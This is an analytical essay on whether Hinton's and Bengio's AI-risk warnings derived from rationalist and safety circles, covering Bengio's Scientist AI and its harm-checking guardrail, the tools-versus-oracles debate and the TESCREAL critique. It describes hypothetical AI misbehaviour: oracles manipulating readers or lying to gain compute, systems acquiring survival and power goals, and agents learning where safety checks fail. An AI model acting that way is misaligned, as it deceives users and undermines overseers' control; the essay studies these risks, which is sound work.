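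The argument that frightened Hinton in early 2023 was about digital copies. It starts from how companies train large models. They make many copies of a network and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how every weight should change to improve its performance on its own data. The computers average these changes and apply the average to all the copies. The copies stay identical, and each learns from data given only to the others.

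People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a change that helped one brain would be useless in another. According to Digital Watch, Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that he produces sentences and the listener tries to work out how to change their brain so that they might have said them. Analog computers have the same problem. In the abstract of his May 2023 lecture, reproduced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

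Copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion bits every time they update. At the 39 bits a second that Bengio gives for speech, a person would need about 800 years of nonstop talking to pass on as much. Hinton uses a rougher figure of about 100 bits a sentence, which would mean ten billion sentences. An abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

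These comparisons probably exaggerate how much the copies learn from one another, since many of the bits in an update repeat information the copies already have. But even if only one bit in a thousand were new, a speaker would need to talk continuously for about ten months to match a single update.

The argument is good evidence that digital systems can learn from far more data than any person, but not that they will want to harm anyone, since a network that only translated documents could use exactly the same training method. In his more careful statements, Hinton separates what these systems can do from what they will want. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a November lecture at MIT, he wrote that "if a digital super-intelligence ever wanted to take control" people probably couldn't stop it. He called making sure that it never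 wanted to "the most urgent research question in AI". He also thought that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and didn't evolve. To argue that fast learning would lead to a takeover, he needs the argument about subgoals or a person with bad intentions.

Other people had noticed the advantage of copying long before 2023. Ray Kurzweil pointed out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers can share what they learn, while he couldn't download his knowledge of French or *War and Peace* to a reader. Bostrom came even closer in *Superintelligence*, where he imagined a billion copies of an AI program synchronising their databases so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

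Hinton could have read this passage in Bostrom by the time they met in 2015, but he had good reasons to think of the argument on his own. Google's engineers were already training copies of a network in parallel by 2012, and in 2018 he told Ford that very advanced intelligence would need many systems to exchange what they learned. In December 2022 he published a paper contrasting digital models, which people can copy, with "mortal" ones, whose knowledge is lost when their hardware fails. The same comparison alarmed him a few months later. Since the conclusion was about his own research project, he probably didn't need anyone in the safety community to reach it.

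Bengio, who credits Hinton with the argument, even tells readers of his FAQ to start about 21 minutes and 37 seconds into Hinton's talk.

### Scientist AI

Bengio designed Scientist AI, the system LawZero is developing, because he thinks current chatbots acquire goals that nobody chose, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for pleasing people or completing tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that said only "Reinforcement learning is evil."

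Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could learn from much the same text as a chatbot, but its designers would label most of that text as things somebody said. For example, "the Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat". They would label a much smaller set of statements, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, as facts. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the system would have to estimate the probability that it is flat. It would also consider other explanations, such as the person belonging to a group with false beliefs. Users could then ask whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say about it.

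Training aims to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from its starting assumptions and all the available data. The most important safety rule is that trainers may score the system only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. Under this rule, training would give the system no reason to do so. It could still predict the effects of its own answers, but without being trained to prefer any of them.

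Before the finished system released an answer, ordinary software would also use the same predictor to estimate how likely the answer was to cause harm, and would withhold it if the risk was above a limit that people had set. Bengio doesn't think anyone can write a mathematical definition of harm. Uncertainty about what counted as harm in a particular case would make the predictor's estimate less certain, and the software would probably withhold the answer. This is a little like Russell's robot, which also becomes more cautious when it is uncertain about what people want.

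Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors at any given level of accuracy, multiplied by the factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If one predictor in a billion was dangerous and training made such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to carry out a difficult plan. They expect the increase to be small because nothing in training rewards such a plan.

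The proof is useful mainly because it shows what would have to be true. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but doesn't measure either for a real system. The limit also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes from too little data, or several predictors working together. In April 2026 Bengio still expected to begin with a "scrappy" version that probably wouldn't meet the mathematical conditions.

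### The older debate about tools and oracles

The safety community had been arguing about AI without goals for more than ten years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, asked on LessWrong why anyone would build an AI agent when they could build a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that a very capable planning program could still be dangerous, since people might not be able to tell whether its plans were safe. In a paper the same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an "oracle" AI, which would only answer questions, could still manipulate the people who read its answers.

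Bengio knew these ideas by mid-2023. In his FAQ, he wrote that he was "quite confident" people could build safe superhuman oracles if they gave up on agency, and that such systems could be "just tools" that approximate Bayesian posteriors. The FAQ already contained most of Scientist AI, in the safety community's vocabulary, two years before he launched LawZero.

He told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had assumed they would have to use reinforcement learning to train an oracle to make good predictions. Such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or even kill everyone, since a world without people would be easier to predict. This is a fair criticism of some designs, but it oversimplifies the older debate. Armstrong, for instance, had proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody read, so that it couldn't gain anything by influencing its readers.

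The 2026 paper credits earlier work more generously. It describes most of that work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, and says its own design took inspiration from a 2017 paper by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy. Kramár had worked with Krueger and Bengio on a 2016 paper about training neural networks. So Bengio had already collaborated with at least one person who wrote about containing dangerous AI, though it isn't clear that they ever discussed it.

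Bengio has added mainly the training method, including the labels, the explanations in ordinary language and the proof. These are close to the work on reasoning and probability he was doing before he became alarmed about AI.

### The objection that people want agents

The main practical objection to Scientist AI is that it only makes predictions, while companies want AI systems that can act. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer popular in rationalist circles, made a similar argument in 2016. He expected agents to outperform tools because agents can act without waiting for a person and can choose what to learn from. Wiblin put the objection to Bengio, who admitted that he could have presented his idea better. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), for instance, had presented Scientist AI as a non-agentic system that could monitor agents.

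Bengio gave Wiblin two replies. In the short term, companies could use the predictor to check their existing agents and block any action that seemed too likely to cause harm. In the longer term, he wants to turn the predictor into an agent. Software could use it to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose the best one. The same method could also choose experiments, by estimating which one the system would learn most from.

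This makes the proposal more useful, but it brings back part of the problem Bengio was trying to avoid. In 2023 he warned that it would be easy to write a "wrapper" that turned a safe oracle into a dangerous agent, and he now wants to write a safe wrapper. The part of the system that chooses actions may learn to find cases where the safety check is wrong. Bengio proposes training one network to do both jobs together, so that the agent avoids situations in which the safety check is uncertain. He says that similar mathematics will cover this design, but the 2026 paper explicitly leaves the safety of such agents out of its proof, which makes his long-term reply weaker than his short-term one.

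Wiblin also raised the concern that Scientist AI might arrive too late. Bengio expects it to cost about as much as current systems, but a full agent would need about as much computing power as the best models, and LawZero can't afford that much. He hopes that results from smaller models will persuade companies or governments to pay.

### Where the arguments came from

| Argument | Earliest clear source | Who uses it | Borrowed or their own? |
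|---|---|---|---|
| People may lose control of machines that are smarter than they are | Turing, 1951 | Both | An old and simple idea that either man could have had himself |
| Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to survive and gain power | Omohundro, 2008, after an example from Minsky | Both | Borrowed by Bengio, who credits the safety literature; probably borrowed by Hinton |
| A machine may pursue the goal people gave it and not the one they meant | Wiener, 1960 | Bengio, with Russell's examples | Borrowed, largely from Russell |
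| A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them turn it off | Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016 | Neither relies on it; Bengio mentions Russell's approach | Russell's group's own |
| AI systems may pick up a wish to survive by imitating people | Unclear; Bengio cites Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | Bengio, and sometimes Hinton | Partly borrowed by Bengio; unclear for Hinton |
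| Identical digital copies can pool what they learn | Kurzweil, 1999; a closer version in Bostrom, 2014 | Both | Probably Hinton's own reasoning, though others had the idea first; Bengio took it from Hinton |
| An AI system that only predicts and explains could be useful and safe | Karnofsky on tools, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on oracles, both 2012 | Bengio | The general idea is borrowed; the training method is mostly his group's own |

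## Do these contacts undercut the labs' independence from rationalist circles?

Neither Mila nor the Toronto lab seems to have formally claimed that rationalist circles had no influence on its founder's warnings. Other people usually make that claim for them, mostly by presenting Hinton and Bengio as scientists who became frightened of their own invention and not mentioning anyone who worried earlier.

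### Who claims independence

In a November 2023 email to Brownell, the closest thing to a formal statement on the question, Bengio wrote that he was not affiliated with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety and did not identify as an effective altruist. She had also asked what effect, if any, the TESCREAL ideologies had had on his views, but he didn't directly address that. Hinton didn't reply to her. She concluded that it was unclear whether the two men shared the worldview of Bostrom and Yudkowsky or only their concern about AI.

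Bengio's denial that he was affiliated with the Future of Life Institute may well be accurate, but he was closer to the institute than the denial suggests. He had personally asked Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, to sign its pause letter. In June 2023 he argued alongside its president, Max Tegmark, in a public debate on whether AI research threatens human existence. His lack of affiliation therefore doesn't show that he worked independently of the institute.

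Bengio has also been open about where the idea came from. He told Lovely that people in "some communities" had been thinking about it for at least fifteen years before he came across it. He would be unlikely to volunteer this if he wanted credit for working it all out alone.

The claim is more useful to his admirers. On effective altruism's online forum, a member who posts as jai introduced Hinton and Bengio as winners of computing's highest honour and then quoted their fears. Experts like these are more persuasive if they reached their conclusion without the forum's help. Lovely made a different point, calling Bengio a counterexample to the view that people who worry about extinction ignore the harm AI does now. That is true, but it concerns Bengio's priorities rather than the source of his arguments.

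The two men had contact with the safety community before 2023, so they were not isolated from it. A more modest claim for their independence, which critics also dispute, is that they had heard the community's arguments for years but changed their minds for reasons of their own.

### The critics' case

Gebru and Torres made their fullest case in the journal First Monday in 2024. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to technology transforming human beings or carrying intelligence into space. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the ideals behind the pursuit of human-level AI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics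 tradition. It also argues that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building such AI, who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

Torres justifies treating seven ideologies as one bundle largely by pointing to people who belong to several of them. At Truthdig's public event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres used the example of Bostrom, who has ties to both rationalists and effective altruists. Torres also told Brownell that people in the bundle share a belief that AI will bring either utopia or annihilation.

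Gebru applied this to Bengio by name in May 2023, after he published an essay on how AI systems might go rogue. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reproduces her tweet, which said he had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" and was prominently citing people like Bostrom. She had a particular reason to object to Bostrom, because that January Torres had publicised a 1990s email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised and called the email disgusting, but didn't explicitly disavow the idea that some racial groups are less intelligent than others.

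This criticism has continued. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in May 2026, the sociologist Alex Hanna named Bengio and Hinton among those who had "really gotten lost in the sauce". Her co-host, the linguist Emily Bender, said that many scientists who give such warnings no longer do science.

The critics don't need to show that either man is an effective altruist. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the First Monday paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) notes its concession that people who work on human-level AI may not see how close they are to these views. Bengio could therefore sincerely deny any membership and still have picked up the habit of seeing AI as salvation or doom. Brownell found both outcomes in the October 2023 paper Bengio wrote with Hinton and others, which described an end to sickness if things went well and a loss of human control if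 they didn't. People who see only those two outcomes may overlook who suffers in the meantime. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, adds that the field's own organisations produced its safety frameworks without democratic debate or consultation with the communities affected.

Other critics focus on funding. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's headlines, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt used public grant records to argue that effective altruist funders had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She traced over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money to Open Philanthropy and nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's to Musk. Those two organisations published the two open letters of 2023, of which Bengio signed both and Hinton signed the second.

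David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump, later cited her research in support of a much broader claim. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires.

The funding argument is stronger if it doesn't allege a plot, since nobody had to pay Bengio to change his mind. Donors supported a small field for years while most AI researchers ignored it, so when ChatGPT alarmed him, there were already papers to read, letters to sign and colleagues who agreed. Kyunghyun Cho, who developed attention with Bengio in Montreal and now teaches in New York, told Brownell that the abundance of this funding had probably influenced what junior researchers chose to study. If he is right, Hinton and Bengio met more worried young scientists than they otherwise would have. Freethink's *Media has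 a blind spot when covering the AI panic* asks journalists to tell readers that rationalists and effective altruists have shaped the debate, which seems a fair request.

### Where the critique fits badly

Gebru and Torres mainly want to explain why people are trying to build human-level AI, and Bengio has spent much of his time since 2023 trying to slow those people down. Lovely asked him about Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly thinks it "speciesist" to put people ahead of machines. Bengio answered that Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him the creeps. He wanted governments to criminalize work towards AI that could overpower people and was designed to have its own interests. On this account, Sutton's hopes for the future are much closer than Bengio's to those of transhumanists, yet Sutton rejects the warnings about AI.

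Gebru's evidence, that Bengio cited Bostrom, shows that he was using the safety community's work by May 2023. He doesn't dispute that, but "fully" is hard to defend. Within a couple of months he published an FAQ in which he complained that a small group, most often white men from the richest countries, controls the development of AI. He also recommended Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. A critic could answer that recommending books takes no commitment. Still, he had endorsed much of this in the Montreal Declaration five years earlier, when he had no extinction warning to protect from criticism.

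His argument doesn't depend on longtermism either. In the FAQ, he explains that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention because its probability must be multiplied by its size, and he doesn't appeal to the trillions of people who might live later. He expects superhuman AI within about 20 years, so most of the people he fears for are already alive.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything. It probably tells us something about the history of some AI companies, but it is a poor way to judge whether a particular scientist thought for himself. DAIR's page quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and people who want to speed up AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". If alarm about AI, enthusiasm for it and sincere denial of TESCREAL influence are all compatible with that influence, nothing Bengio or Hinton could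 say would count as evidence against it.

### Where they first met the idea

The critics are almost certainly right about where Bengio got the idea. He and Krueger both say that he heard it years before ChatGPT, and Krueger had found it online.

Hinton's case is less clear. He already had an opinion when he talked to Bostrom in 2015, and nobody knows where he got it.

Defenders of the labs' independence often point out that Turing and Russell both raised worries about AI safety before Yudkowsky had an institute. This shows that a computer scientist could arrive at such worries without help from LessWrong, but not that Bengio did.

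Russell is also a less independent source than he first appears. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a timeline that dates his widely read warning to April 2014. He wrote the warning with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Tegmark, and the Future of Life Institute was founded the following month. Brownell reports that Russell's centre at Berkeley has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Russell had begun to worry on his own, but he had gained many allies in the safety community by the time Bengio read *Human Compatible* in 2019.

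### Why they accepted it

The best evidence that Bengio and Hinton reasoned independently is how long they remained unconvinced. Bengio knew the argument for about ten years and Hinton for at least eight. If hearing it from intelligent people had been enough, they would have been alarmed long before ChatGPT. Something must have changed in early 2023, and both say it was the technology. In his FAQ, Bengio answers a sceptic who thinks that planning for superhuman AI now is like writing aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers had flown. "I used to think exactly like this," he replies, and explains that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his forecast. Hinton was also influenced by his failed attempt to make brain-like hardware compete with digital computers, in which no rationalist was involved.

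People around them were also changing their minds that winter, so social pressure could have contributed. But by their own accounts, both were uneasy before either open letter appeared, and Grosse's encouragement came after Hinton had become frightened.

Bengio's opinions since then don't look copied. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he told 80,000 Hours (2026) that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is probably now more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he thinks Scientist AI could prevent the latter. Yudkowsky has always put accidental loss of control first. Bengio was already talking about surveillance and concentrated power in 2018, so in this respect he has returned to an old worry of his own.

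None of this makes his reasoning wholly independent, because his conclusion also rested on Russell's argument that control was hard.

### What LeCun's case can show

Yann LeCun had most of the same contacts and came to the opposite view. He was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto and shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. According to Conn's programme, he gave a talk at Asilomar in 2017 and then sat on a panel with Bengio. He also signed the conference's principles. Two years later, Bengio publicly challenged him to answer Russell's point about off-switches. In June 2023, LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark in the debate.

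LeCun's example therefore refutes the crudest version of the critics' story, that contact with the safety community is enough to convert a deep-learning pioneer. Sutton's does too. He was also at Asilomar and has read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark, but he told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument."

One or two researchers who stayed calm despite early contact, as LeCun did, can't show that contact made no difference. Suppose that 20% of leading researchers would have become alarmed after ChatGPT without early contact, and that contact raised this to 60%. Even with such a large effect, 40% of those with early contact would have stayed calm, compared with 80% if contact had no effect. LeCun's calm is therefore only twice as likely if contact does nothing as if it triples the chance of alarm, so it is weak evidence that contact had no effect. Hinton and Bengio can't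 show that contact did have an effect, because people ask about their contacts only because they became alarmed.

LeCun differed from Bengio in other ways. He worked for Facebook, later Meta, which was selling AI, and he has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. According to GZERO Media's *GZERO AI Video*, Bengio thinks they both accept that AI could threaten humanity's existence but disagree about when that might happen and whether the industry can contain it. Bengio also suggests that executives like LeCun may be playing the risk down.

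LeCun might describe the disagreement differently. But if Bengio is right, LeCun's position is close to the one Bengio held in 2018, when he thought there was plenty of time and that engineers would cope. Both had heard the argument by then, but only Bengio later changed his forecast. Neither could have learned from attending a conference in 2017 how good chatbots would be in 2023.

Measuring the effect of contact properly would require comparing many researchers who had contact with many who didn't. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be hard because people who were already interested were the most likely to attend the meetings, and by 2023 almost everyone in AI had heard some version of the argument.

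### Did the safety community supply the frame?

Early contact with AI safety ideas might have influenced Bengio and Hinton in a way that their recollections would easily miss. A smoker who ignores his doctor for ten years and quits the day he coughs blood will say that the blood made him stop. He will be right about the date, but he knew what the blood might mean because the doctor had told him. Many people who saw ChatGPT thought about homework or their jobs. Bengio and Hinton could have seen it as a danger to humanity because other people had already explained what such a machine would be a sign of.

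Bengio comes close to confirming that the AI safety community influenced his views when he gives Russell's book part of the credit for them. But he feared misuse first, and loss of control became central only after he had read more about AI safety, which is some evidence against that influence. The community's framing therefore seems to have affected his conclusions more than it affected his first reaction.

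Hinton's independence is harder to judge. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he may have reached that view without Bostrom. LeCun had access to the same framing and didn't use it, which suggests that the framing has little effect on someone who isn't impressed by AI systems.

The framing probably did influence Bengio, and perhaps Hinton. That makes both of them less original, but not necessarily less likely to be right, just as a smoker who learned from a doctor that smoking is dangerous is still right about the danger.

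### Who paid

Funding is the weakest reason to doubt the 2023 warnings. Hinton has no known safety grant from before 2026. Mila received its first in 2017, but the grant was small for the institute, and Bengio remained unalarmed after it. By Brownell's count, Open Philanthropy had made at least six grants by late 2023 to researchers at Canadian universities and institutions for work on AI ethics and alignment. These grants may have affected which students were around, as Cho suggests, but they didn't give Hinton or Bengio a financial reason to be afraid.

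The critics' case has been stronger since 2025. Safety donors helped start LawZero, and although governments have now promised it far more money, all of its backers are paying for work on the dangers of AI. It would be awkward and expensive for Bengio to announce next year that he had been wrong. This is a reason to give his 2023 statements more weight than his recent ones, but it is not evidence of whether he is sincere.

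This standard should also apply to the sceptics. LeCun was paid by a company with far more money at stake than any safety charity, and dismissing him for that would be just as lazy.

### When the source of an idea matters

Rejecting or accepting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the disputes between AI's critics, reports that some researchers in AI ethics think the TESCREAL ideologies' influence undermines "the moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment. They could be right about moral legitimacy. If the founders of a field cared little about poor or Black people, that is a good reason to check whose interests its priorities serve. It doesn't follow that the work lacks intellectual legitimacy. Bostrom's email was vile, but whether a capable AI system would have a reason to avoid being switched off depends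 on how people build and train it.

Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the mistake of trying to refute an idea by investigating the people behind it, because their subject is motives and harms. It would be unfair to respond to them as if they had made that mistake.

People make the same mistake in reverse when they believe in the danger because a Nobel laureate does. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) objects to a documentary that sets the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom it describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. If scientific standing counts for that much, it should count for Hinton and Bengio too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a better approach. It puts Hinton and Bostrom in the same camp, but it judges three popular objections to their worries on the merits. It also finds that hardly any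 scholars have set out the sceptical position rigorously.

Most people can't check the arguments themselves, however, and have to rely on experts. They may reasonably think that a claim is more likely to be true if the safety community, Hinton and Bengio all make it. How much more likely depends on whether they reached that view independently, so the origin of their beliefs matters here.

### Correlated witnesses

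Suppose some birdwatchers glimpse a hawk at dusk. One in five hawks in the area belongs to a rare species, the rest belong to a common one, and each watcher identifies the species correctly 80% of the time. The first watcher shouts that it is the rare one. What should a bystander think after hearing from the others?

| What the watchers say | Chance that the hawk is rare |
|---|---|
| The first says "rare" | 50% |
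| A second says "rare" but is only repeating the first | 50% |
| A second says "rare", with an even chance that he is only repeating the first | 60% |
| A second says "rare" without having heard the first | 80% |
| A second and a third both say "rare" without having heard anyone else | 94% |
| A second hears the first and says "common" anyway | 20% |

The lab researchers' agreement with rationalist circles is much weaker evidence if they may have picked up their views there. Copying can't explain dissent, so LeCun's and Sutton's disagreement deserves a good deal of weight by this reasoning, unless they had some other reason to disagree, such as an employer's interests or a wish for machines to succeed humanity.

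Bengio held out for ten years, which suggests that he wasn't just repeating what he heard. If he had been inclined to do that, he would have agreed with Krueger in 2015. Instead, he heard the argument, rejected it, and changed his mind when the evidence became clearer. His agreement is therefore worth more as evidence than in the 60% case, though less than if he had never heard the argument. The same is true of Hinton, who told Bostrom in person that AI was at least 55 years away.

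Hinton and Bengio's agreement with each other may be weaker evidence than their agreement with the rationalists. They have worked in the same small field for decades, trust many of the same people, and reacted to the same few chatbots within the same few months. These shared influences could have led them to the same mistake even if they had never spoken, and by May 2023 Bengio was also listening to Hinton.

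Signatures on a public statement should be discounted even more. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its sentence on extinction was meant partly to publicize the growing number of concerned experts, and it listed Hinton and Bengio first. Anyone who signed because those two had signed added very little evidence.

The answer also depends on which claim is at issue. On how soon AI might match human abilities, Hinton and Bengio had their own evidence and the expertise to interpret it, so they add perhaps one and a half independent judgements to the safety community's view. On why such AI would be hard to control, Bengio took most of his argument from Russell and the safety literature, and Hinton probably borrowed his too. Their support still makes the argument more credible because they were able to check it. But LeCun and Sutton also checked it and weren't convinced, and their judgements should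 be counted as well.
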